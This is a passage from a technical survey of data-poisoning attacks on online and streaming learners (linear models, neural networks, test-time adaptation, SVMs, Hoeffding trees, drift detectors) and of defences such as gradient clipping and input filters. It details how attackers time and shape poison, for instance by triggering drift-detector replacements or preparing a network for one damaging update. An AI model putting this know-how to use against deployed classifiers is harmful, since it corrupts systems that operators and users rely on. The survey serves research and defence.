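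The same reasoning applies to a learner that mixes poisoned labels with clean ones. If the attacker controls a random share ρ of each large batch and is penalized only for changing those labels, the learner settles ρ/(ρ + C) of the way to the target, so reversing it requires C to be below ρ. It also requires extreme labels. With ρ = 0.1, the attacker has to move each controlled label by five times the distance between the clean label and the target's. If the learner rejects labels beyond the target's, this attacker can move it at most 10% of the way.

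This figure changes a lot if the attacker can choose which labels to control. In the linear model with normally distributed inputs, the 12.4% of examples with the largest clean scores supply half of the learner's training signal. Reversing only those labels brings the learner to the threshold. A limit on the share of poisoned labels therefore protects the learner much less when the attacker can pick the examples.

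### Four strategies, and tests on images

Margiotta and colleagues compared four strategies that differ in what the attacker has to know:

- A constant attack uses the same strength for every batch.
- A greedy attack chooses the strength from the current model and batch, weighing the cost of altering the labels against the learner's distance from the target after the next update.
- A learned attack uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning.
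- A clairvoyant attack plans with the whole stream in view.

The greedy attack came close to the clairvoyant one, so the learned policy could improve on it only slightly. The linear model explains why. When steps are small, the effect of a change depends on the current batch and on how quickly the learner forgets. The rate of forgetting depends on the average of many later batches, which the attacker can predict without seeing them.

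Margiotta and colleagues then attacked four image classifiers. Logistic regression and LeNet, a small neural network, classified MNIST digits, while the larger networks VGG11 and ResNet18 classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The results confirmed the theory's main predictions, and they conclude that greedy attacks can be extremely efficient, especially when data arrive in small batches.

The proofs cover only linear learners. A neural network doesn't move along a straight line between two sets of weights, so the formula 1/(1 + C) may not give its final position. These tests support the general pattern, but a critical C calculated for a linear learner can't be carried over to ResNet18.

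### Why greedy attacks fail in one study and succeed in the other

Both studies call an attacker who looks one update ahead "greedy", but the two attackers value that update differently. The greedy attacker in Zhang and colleagues compares the penalty for a change with its benefit at the next step only. Margiotta and colleagues give that benefit an adjustable weight and tune it beforehand.

The linear model shows how much this weight matters. Let W be the weight on the learner's squared distance from the target after the next update. With large batches, the learner settles at Wη/(C + Wη). For η = 0.01 and C = 1, this gives:

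| Weight W | Final position | Long-run cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% of the way | 0.98 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.83 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.83 |

The best weight W is 1/η, or 100. One update moves the model by only 1% of the gap between its position and the attacker's labels, but the displacement then lasts for about 100 updates. An attacker with W = 1 therefore counts the full penalty for each change but only about a hundredth of the benefit. Setting W = 100 accounts for the long-run value of the displacement, even though the attacker still looks only one step ahead.

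The clustering test fits this explanation. If we consider one centre alone, the greedy attacker shifts each example by about a tenth of the distance between the centre and its target, and the centre settles at about 1.18, far short of 3. An attacker who counts all later effects, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, values a displacement about 50 times as highly as the greedy attacker does and can hold the centre at about 2.7.

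It also explains why the planner needed a long horizon. In this simplified model, a 20-step plan covers 33% of a change's discounted future effect and an 80-step plan covers 80%. For a learner that never forgot, the figures would be 18% and 55%. Zhang and colleagues note that planning one step ahead is the same as the greedy attack, and that their 20-step planner behaved somewhere between the greedy and optimal attacks.

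The studies also measure attacks differently, which widens the gap. Zhang and colleagues start from a random model and add up discounted costs, so the high cost of the attacker's early push counts heavily. In several of their logistic regression tests, the far-sighted attackers had a higher total cost than no attack for about the first 50 steps, and made up the difference later. Margiotta and colleagues evaluate attacks at steady state, where that early cost no longer matters.

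For logistic regression, a formula in the published paper by Zhang and colleagues scores the model before the current update, which the current change can't affect. A greedy attacker who followed it literally would never alter anything. The formula in their 2019 version scores the updated model, which fits the small gain they report. The 2019 formula is the one to use when reproducing the comparison.

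The poor results of greedy attacks are therefore weak evidence that a learner is safe from short-sighted attackers. By tuning one number, such an attacker can gain most of what a clairvoyant attacker would, at least when steps are small and the data don't change over time. To tune it, the attacker must know the step size and be able to simulate the learner before the attack.

### When the data change, the learner resists or the stream is short

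Both studies draw examples independently from a fixed distribution. If spammers switch to a new campaign, the planner will be using a poor forecast sampled from old messages, and a weight tuned on the old stream may be wrong for the new one. Not knowing the rest of the stream would then hurt the attack more than either study suggests.

Neither study gives the learner a defence. A penalty for altering data discourages large changes, but the learner accepts whatever the attacker sends. By contrast, Wang and colleagues tested attacks that used only past data against filters, and Bose and colleagues calculate guarantees against attackers who watch the model and adapt.

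The theory of Margiotta and colleagues also covers only long-run behavior, so it leaves out attacks that build up to one sudden collapse, such as the one by Pang and colleagues. Even a steady attack can take a long time to have a visible effect. With η = 0.01, large batches and an exactly reversed target, the best constant attack reverses the learner after about 138 updates at C = 0.5 and about 298 at C = 0.9. A test that stopped after 250 updates would show perfect accuracy at C = 0.9, although the attack was strong enough to succeed.

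## Neural networks updated on live data

In a linear classifier with L2 regularisation, later small updates always shrink an early displacement of the weights, because the curvature h is never below λ. In a neural network, the curvature changes as the weights change, and it can be negative in some directions. Each update multiplies a displacement in such a direction by 1 − ηh, which is then greater than 1, so the displacement grows. If h stayed at −2 with η = 0.005, the displacement would be more than 50 times as large after 400 updates.

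The backward recurrence also becomes slow to compute. REPLAY, a method from Engstrom and colleagues, reduces storage, but each backward step still has to differentiate through a gradient computation, which takes two to three times as many operations as computing the gradient. An attacker on a live stream may have only seconds before the next batch arrives.

Operators can also stop training when they see accuracy fall, which favours attacks that do their damage in a single update.

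### Holding accuracy steady until one update breaks the model

Accumulative poisoning, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2021, gets around this monitoring. The attacker uses many updates to prepare the model while its accuracy barely changes. A single update on a later batch, called the trigger batch, then sharply reduces accuracy.

Let V(w) be the loss on clean held-out examples and B(w) the loss on the trigger batch. For a small step, one update on the trigger batch changes V as follows:

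V(w − η∇B(w)) ≈ V(w) − η ∇V(w)·∇B(w)

A step that helps on one clean batch usually helps on other clean data, so the dot product is normally positive and the update lowers V. A greedy attacker takes w as given and alters only the current batch. In accumulative poisoning, the attacker also alters earlier batches to move the model to weights where the dot product is strongly negative. While doing this, the attacker must keep V(w) from rising more than a fixed tolerance above its starting value.

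Two networks can give identical predictions but respond differently to the same training example. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that its score is abx. Its scores are the same with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1, so the two versions have the same accuracy and loss on any test data. With the logistic loss and a learning rate of η = 0.02, one update on an example with x = 1 and label −1 lowers the score for that example from 1 to 0.97 in the first version and from 1 to −0.46 in the second, where the large a magnifies any change in b. This can't happen in a linear classifier with one feature, because equal scores mean equal weights. The actual attack uses gradients to search for vulnerable weights and need not rely on this imbalance.

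The search takes little compute because it skips the full recurrence. At each preparatory update, the attacker uses the current model as a stand-in for the one that will receive the trigger batch. In one timing test, this took 2.47 seconds per batch, compared with 2.33 for a greedy attack. However, the attacker has to know or control the trigger batch from the start of the preparation, which is hard on a stream of other people's data.

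### Manipulated gradients did far more damage than altered images

Pang and colleagues ran two simulations on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18 network. In both, it had 83.38% accuracy after clean training.

The fall from 82.09% to 27.66% comes from the simulation of federated learning, in which the attacker altered the gradients that clients sent to the server for 1,000 updates but the trigger batch itself was clean.

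In the simulation of ordinary online learning, the attacker could change only the images. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy in the main test fell by at most 11.99 points, from 81.34% to 69.35%. That run also raised the learner's momentum, the share of past updates that carries over into the next one, from 0.9 to 1.1, which someone who only supplies images couldn't do. With normal momentum, accuracy fell by 11.04 points. A poisoned batch with the same pixel limit but no preparation lowered accuracy by 2.86 points, so the preparation made the final update almost four times as damaging.

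With normal momentum, lowering the pixel limit from 16/255 (about 0.06) to 8/255 reduced the drop from 8.92 points to 5.26.

Another test varied the share of each batch that the attacker altered.

| Share of each batch altered | Accuracy before the trigger batch | Accuracy after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77.98% | 65.95% | 12.03 |
| 80% | 80.30% | 68.21% | 12.09 |
| 60% | 78.54% | 66.14% | 12.40 |
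| 40% | 81.31% | 73.86% | 7.45 |
| 20% | 81.90% | 76.41% | 5.49 |
| 10% | 81.37% | 75.14% | 6.23 |

An attacker who controlled a tenth of each batch still got about half the effect of one who controlled all of it. The effect doesn't shrink steadily as the attacker's share does, so differences of about a point between rows mean little. The preparation had already caused a drop of 1.5 to 5.4 points before the trigger batch arrived.

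### Gradient clipping and its cost

With gradient clipping, the learner scales down any gradient longer than a set limit before using it. The next table gives accuracy after the final update in the federated simulation. The middle column shows accuracy under the most damaging of four strengths of a one-step attack, and the last column shows accuracy under the setting that produced the 27.66% result.

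| Limit on gradient length | One manipulated update, no preparation | Clean trigger batch after 1,000 manipulated updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.18% | 21.73% |
| 10 | 70.16% | 27.66% |
| 1 | 83.14% | 69.54% |
| 0.1 | 83.66% | 80.98% |

Without clipping, an attacker who controls gradients can reduce the network to guessing among ten classes with one enormous gradient, and doesn't need to prepare the model first. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of 1 stops this attack completely. Clipping is less effective when the attacker has prepared the model to react strongly even to gradients of ordinary length.

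The tightest limit nearly protects the model but slows learning from clean data. For example, if clean gradients have length 2, a limit of 0.1 makes every update 20 times smaller. A tight limit is also not always enough. In a test on MNIST digits, Pang and colleagues limited each component of the gradient to 0.1, and an attack with 200 preparatory updates still reduced accuracy to 51.28%. The one-step attack left accuracy at 98.28%.

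The server in these tests clipped the gradient after adding up all the contributions, which helps the attacker. A single client can send a gradient that cancels everyone else's and replaces the total with any vector, which the server then clips as if it were honest. The attacker therefore needs only one client in a batch of 100, whereas the 4.76% count of poisoned data assumes control of every contribution during the preparation. If the server clips each client's gradient before adding them, an attacker with M clients can contribute at most M times the limit, so the table may understate how well clipping can work. A learner that updates after every example already clips each contribution separately.

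*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) aims to detect the preparatory phase of an attack by comparing the current model's outputs on a batch with those of earlier versions of the model. The difference between poisoned and clean batches became clearer as the comparison reached further back. This test requires operators to keep old models, which many streaming systems don't do.

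### Whether poisoned data can match manipulated gradients

The gap between the two simulations raises the general question of how limited attackers are when they can only submit examples. A federated client can send any gradient, whereas an attacker who submits examples can produce only the gradients that the learner computes from them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and a typical network has far more weights, so most gradients don't correspond to any image.

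Earlier work had proved gradient attacks and data poisoning equivalent for convex losses. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) compared them on neural networks, giving both attackers the same access. Each knew the current weights and could choose new material to add to the batch at every update. The data poisoner searched for valid images whose gradients came close to a chosen malicious gradient.

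When the attacker controlled 1% of each batch and sent gradients directly, all three attacks tested reduced a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing. When the attacker sent images instead, two of the attacks only slowed training slightly. The third, which keeps its gradients close to the normal spread of honest ones, made training diverge in three of four runs.

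That result was for plain stochastic gradient descent. Adam, which rescales gradients as AdamW does, withstood poisoned images much better. With 20% of every batch poisoned, the network's best validation accuracy fell from 67.1% to between 61.2% and 62.5%, and the network took 17 to 34 epochs to reach it instead of 4. Manipulated gradients ruined the same learner at a poisoning rate of 1%. Poisoned images can therefore sometimes do as much harm as manipulated gradients, but far less reliably. They also did less damage when they had to resemble real images, and when the operator stopped training early and kept the best model so far.

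Later attacks do not need to redesign the poison at every update. Engstrom and colleagues fixed their poison in advance and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 78%. This is below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data, but still far above chance. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* allowed the attacker to change only labels, but tested softmax regression, which is convex.

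*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input and stop learning if their input stays negative. The researchers put a copy of the network into a state where many unit inputs were negative, then searched for images whose gradients matched the gradients in that state. They added 200 of these images, all with one label, to the 60,000 MNIST training images and shuffled the set. After five epochs, accuracy was about 86–88% in most cases, compared with 96% on clean data.

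This is a large effect for 0.33% poisoned data, but the evidence is weak because each result comes from one run of one small network. Adding 2,000 poisoned images spread over all ten labels did almost no lasting harm. A loss of eight to ten points is also close to one digit's share of the test set, so the network may have failed on a single digit and learned the others normally. When the attackers only reordered 100 clean images and put them first, accuracy fell from 95.93% to 95.04%.

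Theory now gives a reason to expect manipulated gradients to do more harm than poisoned data, even for convex losses. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) considers n workers, f of them malicious, and a server that discards outlying gradients. It analyzes stability, meaning how much the final model's loss can change when one honest example changes. Less stable learning allows a larger gap between performance on training data and on new data. Poisoned data worsen stability by an amount proportional to f/(n − f), while manipulated gradients worsen it by an amount at least proportional to √(f/(n − 2f)) once a third of the workers are malicious. These results don't conflict with the earlier equivalence, which concerned only the loss on training data.

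The proof doesn't establish how much harm manipulated gradients must do when fewer than one third of workers are malicious, and most realistic attackers are in that range. It also assumes the poisoner fixes the data before training starts, while the gradient attacker adapts at every step. A poisoner on a live stream can adapt too, so part of the proven gap may disappear.

### Classifiers that adapt to unlabelled inputs

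Test-time adaptation updates a deployed network on the unlabeled inputs it receives, for example when a camera's images show fog that was absent from the training images. One common method takes gradient steps that make the network's predictions more confident. Another trains the network on its own predictions as if they were labels. An attacker doesn't need to corrupt labels, because any input the service accepts becomes training data.

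Most of these methods also recompute batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch's average from each internal value and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Every input therefore affects how the network processes the others. Suppose 190 honest inputs have values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker adds 10 inputs with the value 10. The batch now has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2.39, so an honest value of 1 becomes 0.21 instead of staying at about 1.

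Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, built the first attack on this weakness. Their attacker knew the network and could see the honest inputs in the batch. The attacker tried either to make the network assign a chosen label to one unaltered honest input (a targeted attack) or to raise the error on all honest inputs (an indiscriminate attack). The researchers tested both attacks on sets of deliberately degraded images, using six adaptation methods and batches of 200.

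| Images | Malicious inputs per batch | Targeted success, six methods | Error on honest inputs, without and with the indiscriminate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 83–93% | 10.7% and 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 99.9–100% | 34.5% and 58.4% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100% | 47.8% and 79.0% |

The error rates are for the method that only recomputes batch normalisation. On ImageNet-C, 10 malicious inputs were enough for a targeted success rate of at least 92.8% with every method.

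In most of these experiments, the attackers ignored the gradient step when designing their inputs, but the attacks still worked. Much of the damage therefore comes from the shared batch statistics, which the network recomputes for the next batch. The attack changes the predictions for other people's inputs in the current batch, but it doesn't necessarily poison the model itself. Success rates measured within one batch can't show how much the gradient steps affect later predictions.

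*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) describes attacks closer to what poisoning means for linear classifiers. The attacker can't choose where poisoned inputs appear in the stream, so the experiments placed them at random, after a period of clean adaptation, or before clean inputs. With random placement, even a low share of poisoned inputs degraded the models significantly.

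### Later attacks with less knowledge

An outside attacker can rarely see other users' inputs. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, retested known attacks without that access and found the adaptation methods more robust than earlier work had suggested. The attack in *R.I.P* (2024) needs even less information. It reuses inputs that the model has already got wrong, without access to the model's weights or anyone else's data, and aims only to ruin performance on at least one class. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated systems whose clients adapt models to their own unlabelled data.

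*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) casts doubt on the reassuring finding of 2024. It assumes an attacker who has the original network but doesn't know the adaptation method, the adapted weights or other users' inputs. The attacker tries to create a backdoor that a chosen pattern triggers, without affecting the answers to other inputs. Pixel changes to the attacker's own inputs were at most 16/255. Across five adaptation methods and two patterns, the success rate was 79–96% on CIFAR-10-C, 67–93% on CIFAR-100-C and 88–97% on ImageNet-C. Without an attack, it was below 4%.

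Su and colleagues designed their attack for another goal, and in its original form it never succeeded at this task on ImageNet-C. After Nguyen and Nguyen rebuilt it around the pattern, it succeeded in 21–54% of cases. The same change raised the success rate of FCA, a 2025 attack by Rifat and colleagues, from zero to 72–96%. Much of the improvement on ImageNet-C therefore came from giving the attack the right objective.

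Operators of these systems have no labels, so they can't measure accuracy, but they can track how often the network predicts each class. On CIFAR-10-C, the new attack barely changed those frequencies. Nguyen and Nguyen also measured how much the attack changed the network's consistency on altered copies of the same input. The change was 20.19 on their scale, about the same as the 20.12 for a version not designed to avoid detection, so an operator who ran this check might notice the attack.

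The defences they tested gave uneven protection:

- **Discarding uncertain inputs** failed, because the network was even more confident about the malicious inputs than about honest ones.
- **Median-based batch normalisation**, which replaces the batch average with a median so that a few extreme inputs matter less, left the success rate at about 80%.
- **Averaging the weights over many updates** cut it to about 13%. When the attackers also blurred, cropped or flipped their inputs, it rose again to about 41%, although they had not designed the attack against averaging.

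Wu and colleagues had earlier mixed the batch statistics with those from training, giving the training statistics a weight of 0.6. This mixing, together with a network trained to resist small malicious changes, reduced the success rate of targeted attacks on ImageNet-C to about 20% with 20 malicious inputs per batch. A higher weight would protect more but lose some of the accuracy gained from adaptation. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a defence that can be added around an existing adaptation method, and its threat model includes harm to later updates as well as to current predictions.

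## Streaming support vector machines, decision trees and ensembles

The influence formula needs a step size, and support vector machines and decision trees don't have one. Their weighting of old and new examples depends on what they keep. A support vector machine retrained on a stream can keep only the examples near its boundary. A streaming tree keeps counts until it has enough data to choose a split, and an adaptive forest discards trees when the data seem to have changed. An attacker would probably do the most damage just before one of these decisions.

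### Support vector machines keep the poison they get wrong

The weights of a linear support vector machine are a sum of training examples, each multiplied by its label and by a coefficient between zero and a cap that the operator sets. Correctly classified examples outside the margin have a coefficient of zero, so removing them doesn't change the model. Examples with a positive coefficient are called support vectors. A misclassified example always has a coefficient equal to the cap.

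A support vector machine can learn from a stream by training on one batch, keeping the support vectors, discarding the rest, and retraining on the kept examples plus the next batch. In *Incremental Support Vector Machine Construction*, Domeniconi and Gunopulos compared incremental schemes and found they performed about as well as training on all the data at once.

Discarding examples should help an attacker. Suppose a batch of 1,000 examples includes 10 with flipped labels, and the learner keeps 50 clean support vectors and all 10 flipped examples. The flipped examples make up 1% of the batch but 17% of what the learner keeps. The 940 discarded clean examples can no longer counteract a later shift of the boundary.

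This poison keeps its full coefficient for as long as the model misclassifies it, whereas a displacement in online gradient descent fades. If the attack moves the boundary far enough for the model to classify the poison correctly, the coefficient drops to zero and the learner discards the poison. Clean data can then pull the boundary back. A learner that keeps only a window of recent batches drops poison when the poisoned batch leaves the window, so an attacker who cares about the final model should poison the last window.

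This is an inference from the training rule. *A Data-driven Attack Against Support Vectors of SVM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) supports part of it, showing that poisoning a small group of support vectors made classifiers perform worse, including on internet traffic. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did not test how long poison lasts in a stream.

*Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams* (Burkard and Lagesse, 2017) studies a targeted attack on a support vector machine that learns from a stream. It examines how the attack affects the usual measures of model performance, then proposes a new measure for detecting such attacks in progress and compares it with the existing ones. If the attacker's target accounts for 0.5% of traffic, misclassifying all of it lowers overall accuracy by only half a percentage point.

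### Hoeffding trees and the first split

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests on its features until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. Domingos and Hulten, in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams*, introduced the Hoeffding tree in 2000 to build such trees from a stream without storing examples. The tree starts as a single leaf that counts how often each feature value occurs with each label. From these counts the learner computes each test's information gain, which is how much the test reduces uncertainty about the label. It splits the leaf when the best test leads the second best by more than

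ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of examples at the leaf, R is the range of the gain (1 for two labels) and δ is the accepted chance of picking the wrong test. For a lead of 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 346 examples, although the paper gives 380. After the split, the new leaves start with counts of zero, and the plain Hoeffding tree never re-evaluates the chosen test.

The Hoeffding bound accounts for random sampling error but not for bias. Domingos and Hulten assume that examples come from a fixed distribution in random order, and poison breaks that assumption. A smaller δ means the attacker must send more poison points, but not a larger share of the stream. *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming Data* points out that the best split's lead over the second best should exceed 2ε rather than ε. With this correction, the tree needs four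 times as many examples and the attacker needs four times as many poison points, so the share again stays the same.

A small calculation shows what poison could do before the first split. Suppose the two labels are equally common, feature A matches the label 90% of the time and feature B matches it 80% of the time. Let δ be one in a million. Like many implementations, the learner has a tie rule, which here makes it split on the leading test once ε falls below 0.05. "Chosen" poison means inserted examples in which B matches the label and A does not.

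| Poison before the split | Share of examples | Examples needed to split | Feature chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 108 | A |
| Random label flips | 9.1% | 290 | A |
| Random label flips | 20% | 1,150 | A |
| Chosen | 9.1% | 2,764 | A or B |
| Chosen | 20% | 142 | B |

If 20% of the examples are poison chosen by the attacker, about 28 poison points are enough to put the wrong test at the root permanently. The tree can still test A one level down, which limits the damage. If the features err independently, each new leaf needs about 54 clean examples before it can test A, and accuracy then recovers from 80% to 90%.

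Blocking the split does more harm. With 9.1% chosen poison, the two features stay tied, and a tree that predicts the most common label in each leaf is right only half the time until the tie rule applies. Some implementations put a simple probability model in each leaf, which would reduce this loss of accuracy. These figures are calculated from the split rule, not measured in an experiment, and they use average gains and ignore sampling noise.

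*Extremely Fast Decision Tree* (2018) describes a variant that splits sooner and replaces a split if later data favour another. An attacker could probably trigger a wrong split in this variant with fewer poison points, but later clean data could reverse it.

A leaf's label, however, depends on a count that weights every example equally. The order in which poison arrives therefore doesn't matter, and random flips at a rate below 50% leave the majority label unchanged on average.

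### Change detectors can hand the attacker a new model

Many streaming ensembles replace members when a detector signals concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The detector usually monitors the classifier's error rate and issues a warning, then an alarm. After the warning, the learner starts training a replacement on new examples, and after the alarm, it switches to the replacement. In an adaptive random forest, each tree has its own detector and replacement.

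The period between the warning and the alarm looks like the best time to insert poison, because a few examples then can determine an entire new model. For example, the Drift Detection Method, one of the earliest detectors, tracks the error rate p over n examples and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It records the lowest value of p + s and the standard deviation at that point. It issues a warning when p + s exceeds this minimum by one of those recorded standard deviations, and an alarm when it exceeds it by two.

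Suppose a classifier has made 100 errors on 2,000 examples, its lowest error rate so far. An attacker then sends consecutive examples whose labels contradict its predictions. The warning comes after the tenth and the alarm after the twentieth, so the replacement classifier is trained only on poisoned examples. An attacker who controls only every other example needs 21 poisoned examples to trigger the alarm, and about half of the replacement's training data is poisoned. In both attacks, about 1% of the whole stream is poisoned.

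The replacement will make many errors on clean data, which should soon set off another alarm, so this attack suits an attacker who acts near the end of the stream or can keep forcing replacements. A forest is harder to take over because most of its trees must change, but the trees all learn from the same stream, so one burst could trigger many detectors at once. An attacker could also keep errors high before a real change so that the change stands out less.

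*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, by Łukasz Korycki and Bartosz Krawczyk, tests poisoned change detection on a large scale. They used six artificial and six real streams, each with between one million and 9.6 million examples. The real ones included network intrusions and traffic from infected household devices. The classifier was always an adaptive Hoeffding tree, paired with one of six detectors. The two attacks were:

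- random label flips on 5% to 25% of the examples;
- between 10 and 100 inserted blocks of 250 artificial examples, each block following a consistent false pattern.

Flips at 5% or 10% lowered accuracy, but it remained acceptable. At higher rates, accuracy approached random guessing on many streams with the five standard detectors. The blocks lowered it further, to below random guessing with all five. Yet 100 blocks contain only 25,000 examples, about 2.4% of a stream that starts with one million and 0.35% of the infected-device stream. The consistency of the poisoned examples appears to matter far more than their number, as expected from the reasoning about replacements.

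The experiment doesn't directly confirm that reasoning, because the attacker didn't time the blocks to a detector's warnings. The adaptive tree also reacts to change by itself, so some of the damage may have occurred without the external detector.

The sixth detector, which Korycki and Krawczyk designed, performed best on all 12 streams under both attacks. It trains a small neural network to reconstruct recent examples and reports a change when the trend in reconstruction error breaks. One protection reduces the weight of outlying examples during training, and another switches off inputs that look corrupted. Reducing the weight of outliers helped more against scattered flips, while switching off inputs helped more against blocks. With neither protection, the detector did only slightly better than the standard ones. The ranking also held when only 5% to 30% of examples had labels.

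Only the paper's rankings are usable, because its summary scores don't match their definition. The score should measure lost accuracy, so lower should be better, but the paper treats higher as better. With five attack levels, the printed formula limits the score to 0.2, but the reported values reach 0.95. The attacks were also designed without regard to how the new detector works, so its lead may not hold against an attacker who designs blocks to get past it.

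### What a poisoning rate of 100% means

*Online AutoML* tests five streaming learners on IoTID20, a data set of network traffic from internet-connected devices. Two are single trees, the plain Hoeffding tree and an adaptive version that can replace branches. The other three are ensembles: an adaptive random forest, leveraging bagging (which trains trees on randomly reweighted examples) and streaming random patches (which also trains each tree on a random subset of the features).

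At the paper's highest poisoning rate, 1.0, the attacker altered every training example. The best F1 scores at that rate among learners defended by adversarial training were 0.904 under label flips and 0.933 under noise. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. This table gives the F1 scores under label flips.

| Learner | No defence: 0% flipped | 40% | 100% | Defence: 0% flipped | 40% | 100% |
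|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.006 | 0.914 | 0.006 | 0.778 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.914 | 0.860 | 0.006 | 0.133 | 0.064 | 0.006 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0.911 | 0.259 | 0.006 | 0.550 | 0.409 | 0.661 |
| Streaming random patches | 0.911 | 0.391 | 0.049 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.904 |

The scores fit a task with two labels, one of which covers 94.2% of the test data. Always predicting that label yields an F1 of 0.914, so the defended score of 0.904 is worse than that of a classifier that learns nothing. Always predicting the other label yields 0.006. Two of the undefended trees therefore behaved exactly as if they always predicted the most common training label, since the larger class kept its majority when 40% of labels were flipped but lost it when all were flipped.

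Flipping every label in a two-label task also leaves the data consistent. A learner would learn the opposite task, and reversing its answers would correct them. An attacker who supplies only part of a stream can't flip every label.

The defence adds to each training batch an extra sample altered by the same attack. On clean data, this adds false labels, and the F1 of streaming random patches falls from 0.911 to 0.124. When the attacker has flipped every label, a second flip restores the true label, which probably explains the score of 0.904. The accuracies support this explanation, since they are 11.2% with no attack and 90.6% with every label flipped, which sum to about 100%. At the 40% rate, the defence helped leveraging bagging but badly hurt three of the other four learners, while streaming random patches fell from 0.391 to 0.191.

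The noise attack moved each feature by at most 10% of its range and did little harm. At the 100% rate, the defence lowered the F1 of all five learners, with leveraging bagging falling from 0.937 to 0.933. The adaptive random forest improved from 0.914 on clean data to 0.980 with 40% noise. Its clean score matched that of a classifier that always gives the same answer, so it had learned little that the attack could damage.

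Leveraging bagging's accuracy fell to 19.1% with 40% of labels flipped, which is harder to explain. About 59% of the training labels should still have been for the larger class, and random errors alone shouldn't push a learner that far below 50%. The researchers leave repeated runs and significance tests to future work, so the result may be an accident of one run.

They also counted how often alarms from one change detector, EDDM, coincided with poisoned examples. Under label flips they found no coincidences, even at the 100% rate, where EDDM raised 10 alarms with leveraging bagging. If every example in the monitored stream had been poisoned, all 10 would have coincided. The alarms and the poison probably belong to different streams. If so, the comparison can't show whether EDDM detects poisoning.

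### What random corruption says about an optimising attacker

Random corruption gives a lower bound on the damage that the best attack with the same budget and powers can do, because an attacker who can choose which examples to corrupt could always choose at random. The collapse of standard detectors under small blocks is therefore a problem even without a cleverer attacker. A Hoeffding tree's survival of 40% random flips would offer little reassurance against chosen ones, even if the tree had learned something to begin with.

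Chosen poison can do much more damage than random corruption. In the two-feature tree, flipping 20% of labels at random delays the right split, while 20% chosen poison produces the wrong one. For linear online learners, Wang and Chaudhuri found that optimised changes did more damage than label flips. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) treats choosing which labels to flip as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker has a limited number of flips and seeks the set that maximises the classifier's error. The method attacks offline learners, but a support vector machine retrained on each window of a stream solves the same kind of training problem each time.

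Attacks on decision trees need a different search method, because a small change to an example usually leaves every split unchanged and so provides no gradient. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) estimates the damage from a poisoned example with little computation by retraining only the part of the tree that the example affects. The attack targets offline trees. Against a Hoeffding tree, an attacker could copy the leaf counts and test candidate poison points before each split, which would take less computation than retraining.

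Ensembles can reduce the damage from untargeted corruption without stopping a planned attack. In one offline test in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022), a single forest's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 77.5% at the highest poisoning level, while a group of 21 forests stayed at about 90%. However, the group was almost five points less accurate than the single forest on clean data. Whether this protection carries over to a stream depends on the change detectors, because if poison makes many members restart together, the ensemble loses the diversity its vote relies on.

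## Filtering incoming examples: what it stops and what it costs

A filter that discards suspicious examples before training determines the feasible set, which is the set of poison points an attacker can use. Wang and colleagues worked out how quickly an attacker can steer online gradient descent under each of four such filters, and tested three of them. Their learner uses the logistic loss with a constant step size and no regulariser.

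### Four filters

Let R be a limit on input length, μ₊ and μ₋ the average inputs (centres) of the two classes, and τ a threshold that the operator sets.

- **Norm bound.** The learner accepts an example if ‖x‖ ≤ R.
- **Trusted labeller.** The norm bound applies, and a person or program outside the attacker's control assigns the label.
- **Distance to class centre.** The norm bound applies, and the input must lie close to the centre of its class: ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ τ.
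- **Slab.** The norm bound applies, and |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)| ≤ τ. This score counts only the distance from the class centre along the line between the two centres.

Two of the filters use class centres, which the operator estimates from a separate set of examples. Slab comes from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), a paper on offline training.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a two-dimensional task has class centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each feature varies normally around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best linear classifier uses only the first feature and gets 2.3% of inputs wrong. The Slab score of an example with label +1 is 2|x₁ − 1|, so a threshold of τ = 1 accepts such examples when x₁ is between 0.5 and 1.5. This keeps 68% of the clean ones.

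### The Simplistic attack

To measure how much a filter slows an attacker down, Wang and colleagues use a deliberately plain method, the Simplistic attack. The attacker has a target model w* and adds poison points at the end of the stream. Each point lies along the direction from the current model to the target:

x = γ(w* − w), with label +1

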